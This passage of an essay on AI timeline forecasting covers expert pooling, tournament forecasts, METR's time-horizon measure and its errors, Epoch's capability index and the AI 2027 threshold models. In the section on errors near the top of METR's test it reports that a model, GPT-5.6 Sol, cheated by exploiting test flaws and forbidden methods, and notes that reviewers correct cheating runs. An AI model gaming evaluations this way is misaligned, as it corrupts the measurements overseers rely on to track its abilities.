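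Suppose that for one of the two experts, all ten true values fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles, five on each side of the median. For the other, two fall below the 5th percentile, two fall above the 95th, and the remaining six are split evenly around the median. Their calibration scores are 0.55 and 0.10, so if their ranges are equally narrow, their weights are 84% and 16%. The combined chance of a threshold within 3 doublings is then 13% if the near expert did better on the test, and 2.5% if the far expert did. For these weights to be useful, the test questions would have to measure skill at locating the threshold, and nobody has such questions for AGI.

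### Disagreement and uncertainty

The variance of an averaged forecast is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, the experts' own uncertainty contributes 9 and the disagreement between them contributes 16, for a total of 25. Logarithmic pooling leaves a variance of 9, the same as if the experts had agreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each account for about half of the variation in forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

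Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed very widely. After combining the questions on tasks and occupations, Adamczewski found that a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date. Readers can also miss the disagreement because the shaded band in the survey's main chart shows only the statistical error in the average, which is small with so many respondents. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

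Some of this spread in forecasts comes from question formats, so better surveys could reduce it. The part that comes from forecasters' different priors about where the threshold lies could remain even if they all saw the same AI progress.

### The tournament's inputs in Cotra's model

Few surveys cover the inputs to a forecast. One exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast, among other things, the price of computation, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms.

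*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Hadshar and the institute, puts the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's biological anchors model. The tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI would need, so the paper keeps Cotra's threshold distribution.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
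| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Compute needed for transformative AI | Cotra's distribution | No forecast |

*Some of Cotra's figures include her 2022 updates.*

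The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the chance that enough compute would be available by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Slow growth in spending was the largest cause. Falling prices and rising spending together double the available compute 0.8 times a year with Cotra's inputs, but only 0.36 times with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress, but this helps only until it reaches the limit in Cotra's model. If that limit is a thousandfold gain over 2020 (an assumed figure) and the threshold is 10³⁵ operations, a hand calculation with the superforecasters' inputs gives a crossing in about 2084.

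The slower trend also made the crossing date more sensitive to the threshold. Once algorithms have reached their limit, a threshold ten times as high delays the crossing by about four years at Cotra's pace and nine years at the superforecasters'. Hadshar notes that even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very early dates if the threshold is low enough.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. The definitions explain part of the difference. The survey required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, while the model only calculates when enough compute becomes affordable. The superforecasters may also have had a higher threshold in mind, or doubted that compute would be enough. Their answers are not enough to separate these explanations.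 The forecasts were also not fully consistent, since the superforecasters gave the same kind of growth only a 3% chance by 2100, which allows 30 more years.

Actual values soon exceeded some of the forecasts' inputs. By 2023, a dollar bought more computation than either Cotra or the superforecasters had expected for the mid-2020s, and the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters had predicted for 2024.

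### The record

The researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Their other forecasts sometimes moved later. The median for full automation went from 2136 to 2164 before falling to 2116, and 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys.

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts in the field had given 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,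 which it did that July. Both groups expected far more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is a good reason to start with the trend when forecasting a measured quantity a few years ahead, and to require strong evidence before departing from it.

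The largest misses were in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a median forecast of about 2054 from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Wave 2* (2025) were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

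Some forecasters did much better. AI Futures Project reports that participants in the public survey on 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated revenue growth. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. His own forecasts were too slow because he assumed a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

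These results mainly test judgments about speed. A person can forecast benchmarks perfectly and still be wrong about which score corresponds to human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes an important difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. Forecasters who expect human-level AI early and those who expect it late did about equally well on the questions for 2025. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Weighting experts by their scores on such questions, as Cooke's method would, could therefore improve the estimate of the trend without reducing uncertainty about the threshold.

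Croxton (2026) reported in November 2026, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A faster trend could explain this three-year change, but it is harder to explain the 22 years between Sentinel's new date and the expert panel's 2050 this way, since 22 years at METR's pace is 61 doublings. Anyone who accepts the later date has to expect the trend to slow sharply, or place the threshold far beyond anything today's benchmarks measure.

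## METR's time horizons as a measuring scale

Converting 22 years into 61 doublings only makes sense if time horizons are measured accurately and a doubling means much the same thing everywhere on the scale. The scale is weakest near and beyond the top of METR's test, which is also where forecasters place their thresholds.

METR designed the measure because models approach the maximum score on most benchmarks too quickly for the results to show a trend. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of HLE, a test covering subjects from chemistry to law. The best model scored 13.4% when HLE came out, and Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. As scores approach 100%, a benchmark can no longer separate good models from better ones, and there is no obvious way to compare its scores with those on a harder replacement. METR's tasks take people from under a minute to about 30 hours, so a single scale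 covers both GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and models that came out three years later.

### From task results to a horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

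METR then runs the AI on every task six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. How long the AI takes does not affect its score, though it is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated and correct the scores.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable AI has a higher α. The slope β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer, since each doubling of task length divides them by e^β.

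GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's two readings for it: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, and one of 25 minutes at 80%. The odds of success are 1 at the first length and 4 at the second, and the two lengths are 2.45 doublings apart. The slope is therefore

β = ln 4 / 2.45 ≈ 0.57,

and each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.76. From these two numbers, the curve gives GPT-5 an 89% chance on a 10-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

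A forecaster who thinks a milestone requires 80% success instead of 50% is in effect raising the threshold by 2.45 doublings, which is about nine months of progress at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can mean that an AI consistently completes some of them and consistently fails others. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. This matters for automation because an AI that fails at random can try again, but a person still has to do the tasks that an AI always fails.

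### The trend since March 2025

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed to have sped up in 2024, but METR had only six data points for that period. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by then. After GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made a very large jump.

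Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that this version also confirmed the faster pace.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 5.8 years |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 3.6 years |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold | 3.3 years |
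| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold | 2.5 years |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 3.0 years |

*METR's estimates of the trend. The last two columns follow from the doubling time.*

With the threshold held fixed, the choice of starting year alone can more than double the wait.

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting on METR's November 20 update. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 5.6 times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes. METR published the two results 20 months apart, so they alone also imply a doubling every 3.6 months.

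This pace describes work that a program can grade. In the same update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that require judgment. The models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and math because computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

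The 3.6-month doubling time may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI is approaching the Superhuman AI Researcher, which depends on research taste.

### Errors near the top of the test

The horizon depends mostly on tasks of about the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If n such tasks determine the reading, the standard error of the horizon is roughly

2/(β√n)

doublings. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time. With GPT-5's slope, 14 tasks give a standard error of about 0.95 doublings, so the true horizon could easily be half or twice the reading. One more success in 14 would raise the horizon by about 40%. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because shorter and longer tasks also help to fix the curve, but near the top of the test there are few longer ones.

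The margin of error had become large by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Its time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about 13 months of progress at the November pace. METR's test had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, according to Cotra, who had joined METR by then. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Many of the human times for these long tasks were guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the test "nearly saturated", and METR warns on its website that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

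METR can reduce the error by adding long tasks, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Going from 14 to 56 would mean adding 42. If each takes a person 40 hours and four people attempt it, METR would have to pay for 6,720 hours of skilled work, more than three years of full-time work for one person. The cost doubles each time the horizon doubles, so at a steady pace of progress it grows about tenfold a year.

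Some errors would remain even with plenty of tasks. METR's task lengths exclude people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, or up to about half a doubling. A constant error of this kind would not affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would, and ErnestScribbler could not rule that out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a typical professional would take longer on those tasks than METR's figures suggest, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

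Cheating by models is a newer source of error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden methods. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those runs.

The horizons at 50% and 80% success also seemed to diverge in early 2026. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was close to the earlier trend at 80%, although its 50% horizon had jumped. This is more likely to be noise, but if it is real, the newest models have a flatter curve of success against task length, and are improving on long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Fithian and Nguyen compared METR's original method, which fits a separate slope to each AI, with one that gives every AI the same slope.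 The common slope predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two trends cannot diverge.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, Cotra made her forecast for the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the time, five hours. The horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up.

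Within weeks, the reading for Opus 4.6 was one doubling short of her median, with ten months of the year left. On March 5 she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the year-end time horizon was over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The November reading of about 40 hours is well above Cotra's January median, but it matches her 80th percentile and is 1.3 doublings short of her March guess. The time horizon grew by 1.7 doublings in the nine months after Opus 4.6's 12-hour reading, slower than METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months. Measured from Opus 4.5's five hours, it grew by three doublings in a year, which is close to that trend. The simplest explanation is that the 12-hour reading was too high, by an amount well within its stated error, and that Cotra raised her forecast too much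 in response. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by November and newer models than GPT-6 Astra were already available. Even so, it shows that a single noisy reading near the top of the test's range can shift a careful forecaster's estimate by two doublings, or about seven months at METR's pace.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Fithian and Nguyen tested whether each doubling of task length t adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t), which can rise quickly over some lengths and slowly over others. They also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

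The reported flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes covers 3.9 doublings of task length. It mostly affects estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give almost the same results, so the finding barely changes the recent trend.

They also estimated each system's general ability from all its successes and failures, without converting that ability into a task length. After rescaling, these ability scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of how much better AI has become at these tasks. Converting that ability into hours of human work is less certain, and any threshold stated in hours depends on that conversion.

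No one has measured this conversion for tasks of more than about 30 hours. The horizons forecasters propose for an Automated Coder start at around a month, so all fall in the unmeasured range. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve there could be unusually flat or steep. Suppose another flat stretch of 3.9 doublings ran from 40 hours to 600 hours. At METR's pace, that climb would take 14 months, but a modest gain in ability could complete it in one or two releases. If each doubling beyond 40 hours were twice as hard as the doublings below 40 hours, the climb would take more than two years.

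Cotra's reason to expect a flat stretch is that longer work is easier to divide. People can't usefully split up an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month-long project fairly easily and nearly always divide projects that take years. Very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. If every large project could be divided into short tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a *team* would take, which would shorten the largest projects and bring their thresholds closer.

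The horizon also depends on the kind of task. When METR's test gave a horizon of 12 hours, Cotra thought AI had one of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a C compiler. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, but the method fails for some kinds of work. As Nguyen and Fithian report, METR found that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

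AI companies may also be training on the kinds of tasks that METR uses. Most tasks in the range that *How to game the METR plot* examined were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills. The post argues that progress in the areas companies work on hardest is unlikely to carry over to other areas, though it does not accuse them of trying to improve their METR results. This objection is mild for forecasts of the Automated Coder, because those areas are close to that milestone, but it is more serious for forecasts of transformative AI.

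### Has the trend begun to flatten?

An S-curve looks like an exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If the time horizon followed one, it would never cross a threshold above the ceiling. In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, the Wharton team whose flattening curves Scott Alexander criticized, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put its turning point in 2025.

The standard S-curve is the logistic function, this time applied to the horizon L over time:

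L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point. At t₀ the horizon is exactly half the ceiling. The longest horizon METR measured for a 2025 model was about six hours, for GPT-5.2, so a turning point in that year implies a ceiling of about 12 hours at most. Opus 4.6's reading of 12 hours was level with this ceiling and so could not settle the matter. A horizon of about 40 hours does settle it. Whatever curve the trend is following, it did not turn in 2025.

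A later turning point is still possible. METR declines to fit S-curves because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The formula shows why. At any moment the growth rate is

r(1 − L/K).

When the horizon is one hour, growth is only 10% below its early rate on a curve with a ceiling of ten hours, and 0.1% below on a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. ErnestScribbler's different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by nearly as much as that 10%. Growth on the ten-hour curve doesn't fall to half its early rate until the horizon reaches five hours. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about where the ceiling is from data collected before a slowdown, and one who expects a slowdown has to argue from its causes.

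*METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power, so the post predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of this. The prediction could still come true in 2027, but anyone who planned for a slowdown in 2026 would have underestimated the speed of the trend by almost a factor of two.

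### Epoch's index as a second scale

In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three measures: the time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of math benchmarks, and Epoch's general index of capability. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

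Several curves that keep getting steeper, including some with no fixed growth rate, predicted almost as well as a single change of pace in 2024. The data therefore could not distinguish that change from superexponential growth, although the two imply very different dates for a distant threshold. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts and without outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is weak evidence because the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, but it fits with gains being largest where companies concentrate their training.

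The general index avoids some of the time horizon's problems. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, which Epoch used for its math index, a model of ability A answers question j correctly with odds of

e^(aⱼ(A − dⱼ)),

where dⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models have taken both old and new benchmarks, the method can place all the questions on one scale, and harder benchmarks can extend it without anyone timing people on month-long tasks.

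The index rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 150 for GPT-5 in 14 months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the index rose another 16 points in a little over a year. This supports METR's finding that progress has not slowed dramatically. But the index has no natural unit, and nobody has an intuition for whether an Automated Coder would score 175 or 250, so forecasters usually convert scores back into hours to reason about a threshold.

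GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra have both been measured on both scales, which allows a rough conversion. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 16 points and the horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 40 hours, or 4.1 doublings, so one doubling corresponds to about four points. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon cleanly because of the cheating, but at this rate it would be about 20 hours, one doubling below GPT-6 Astra's.

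The conversion depends on which benchmarks go into the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on math alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Fable 5.1 is half a doubling behind GPT-6 Astra on the general index but three-quarters of a doubling ahead on the software index.

Errors of this size are too small to explain the gap of about five doublings that Naam found between converted horizons and the horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. Outsiders will struggle to learn more about its causes, because the evidence is inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

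## The AI 2027 forecast: a threshold between one month and 1,200 years

The month after METR published its first time horizons, the AI Futures Project used them in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario in which a leading AI company automates programming in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the two models behind that date. Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario, and Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and interned part-time at METR.

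Their milestone was a *superhuman coder*: AI that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and so cheaply that 5% of the company's computing power can run 30 copies for every human engineer. This is a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. (The project replaced these models in December 2025.)

The simpler model extends the time horizon at 80% success until it reaches a level the forecaster chooses. It then adds about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they release, and shortens the wait to account for AI's help with research.

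### Two ranges for the threshold

Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two years. Both counted in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

Lifland first estimated the threshold in terms of real work. He thought an AI should be able to automate large coding projects if it could fairly consistently finish projects that take the best programmers, with strong incentives, six months. His 80% interval for this project length ran from one week to 12 years. He then estimated the horizon such an AI would have on METR's test, if someone could extend the test that far. This raised the median twentyfold and the top of the range a hundredfold.

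Lifland had two main reasons for raising the threshold. METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, above all the lack of quick and reliable feedback. METR also times people who are competent but new to the code, which makes tasks look longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. Lifland expected this difference to matter less on long projects, because newcomers would have time to learn the code. He also noted that some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict, which would make the test harder than real work and so lower the threshold.

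Lifland's range spans 9.2 doublings for real work and 13.8 on METR's scale. If the error in his estimate for real work is independent of the error in converting it to test tasks, the conversion accounts for about 55% of the variance in his threshold. Researchers can study the conversion with existing AI, at least for shorter tasks. Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI's own work is fairly close to Lifland's factor of 20.

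Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, because they often failed at longer tasks, so an AI with the same horizon might outperform people at many coding tasks. He thought 10 years was a sensible upper bound on the length of the tasks a superhuman coder would have to do, and that an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little human help. But an AI that still needs that help might not be a superhuman coder, so this argument supports the low end of his range better than his median.

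### From thresholds to dates

METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run doubling time of seven months and the 3.5 months in the latest data. A one-month threshold is 667 times as long as 15 minutes, or 9.4 doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in 42 months if that rate held.

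They also considered a trend that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.6. The time for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the threshold requires. In the slowing version, each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, and the total is 45 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months.

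| Threshold | Doublings | Slowing trend | Steady trend | Accelerating trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Jurkovic, 10th percentile) | 6.0 | 35 | 27 | 21 |
| 1 month (Lifland, 10th percentile) | 9.4 | 65 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic, median) | 10.0 | 71 | 45 | 29 |
| 2 years (Jurkovic, 90th percentile) | 14.0 | 125 | 63 | 35 |
| 10 years (Lifland, median) | 16.3 | 168 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland, 90th percentile) | 23.2 | 365 | 104 | 41 |

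*Months from April 2025 until the trend reaches each threshold, before any adjustments.*

On the steady trend, Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold puts the crossing between October 2028 and December 2033, a range of 62 months. On the accelerating trend, the range is only 13 months, from August 2027 to September 2028, and even a threshold of a billion years would be crossed before the end of January 2029. The two forecasters' median thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the crossing by more than two years on the steady trend and less than eight months on the accelerating one.

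When the trend accelerates, the current doubling time affects the crossing date more than the threshold does. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. For a 10-year threshold, that range puts the crossing 20 to 74 months away. This spread is four times as wide as the spread from Lifland's whole range of thresholds.

The data could not show which trend was right, and after 20 months they still can't. For late 2026, the steady trend predicts an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and the accelerating trend predicts about 12. METR's latest 50% horizon is about 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons, which would put the current 80% horizon between 7 and 10 hours, midway between the two predictions. By April 2028, the steady trend would reach 64 hours and the accelerating trend about five years,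 so the evidence that best separates them would come shortly before the accelerating trend crosses Lifland's median.

The forecasters therefore had to choose the growth assumption by judgment. Lifland gave 45% to steady growth, 45% to acceleration and 10% to slowing, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10% respectively. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the method's two big limitations were the shape of the curve and the wide disagreement about the required level.

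### The case for superexponential growth

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about the accelerating curve. The project defends superexponential growth most fully in its December reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. To reach it, the trend has to pass through infinitely many doublings, and they fit into a finite time only if the doubling time shrinks. (Strictly, the authors measure growth against effective compute instead of time, because the supply of chips and researchers may not keep growing at its present rate.)

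Success rates currently fall as tasks get longer, so the authors have to explain why this would stop. They count a success only if the AI is as quick as a person, which means that longer tasks also give it more time. They then imagine human coders who work 100 times as fast as usual. These coders could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the coders can recognize a correct result, they succeed with probability

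1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In METR's data, an AI's attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. A coder who lacks the right idea may still lack it on the 100th attempt, so the thought experiment is weaker for tasks that need insight than for tasks that need luck or patience.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* makes a different objection. Long tasks have many steps, and an AI may make a fatal mistake at any of them. Suppose it makes such mistakes at a constant rate λ per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

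e^(−λt),

which gives an 80% horizon of 0.22/λ hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite until the error rate is exactly zero. Under this model, if AI companies cut the error rate by the same percentage every month, the horizon grows exponentially forever.

The model also predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times as long, so random mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Longer tasks are also harder, and a smarter AI could overcome difficulty completely but not a constant rate of error. The essay's author thinks it is hard to tell whether difficulty or random error is what limits AI today.

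Even if AI will eventually have an infinite horizon, the argument doesn't establish when growth speeds up. Acceleration brings the crossing forward only if it starts below the threshold. For example, a trend that stays steady up to a horizon of 10 years and then rises to infinity crosses Lifland's median threshold after 73 months, the same time as a trend that stays steady throughout.

AI 2027 gives a second argument for an early start, which is that short tasks depend mostly on specialized knowledge that differs from task to task, while longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills improves at many long tasks at once. A 2,000-year project would need almost no skills that a 1,000-year project doesn't.

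To turn this into a number, Lifland estimated how hard various steps are relative to each other. He thought going from one-week to four-week tasks was about two-thirds as hard as going from one-hour to four-hour tasks, and going from one-year to four-year tasks was only about a seventh as hard as going from one-week to four-week tasks. These estimates implied that each doubling of task length takes 7% less progress than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months.

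That is one programmer's impression of human projects, but it is relevant evidence because nobody had measured AI on tasks that long. Lifland has become more confident in superexponential growth, and told AXRP that he now gives it a probability of about 90%.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for acceleration in METR's existing data. It measures the task length at which AI is as reliable as METR's human testers, instead of the length at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual horizon over the same period. The faster trend suggested that AI would match people at all task lengths in about 2026 or 2027. The comparison probably makes AI look better than it is, because the testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, according to METR (2026). The measure is also unstable. When the human and AI curves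 are nearly parallel, a small improvement greatly shifts the point where they cross.

There are also reasons to expect slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a world in which better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, and AI cannot speed up its own development through software alone. In that world, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model assumed that compute growth would halve in 2029. If the horizon's growth halved with it, the steady trend would reach a 10-year threshold after 102 months instead of 73. The accelerating trend would not be delayed, because it would cross the threshold before the slowdown.

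METR's note calls the infinite-horizon argument good but says there is little data on how fast growth will accelerate. In the model that replaced AI 2027's, changing only that rate can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2050.

### titotal's critique and the corrections

titotal objected that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the horizon is today. The date depends only on the present doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks: 4.5 months divided by 10% is 45 months. Someone who put today's horizon at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would get the same answer.

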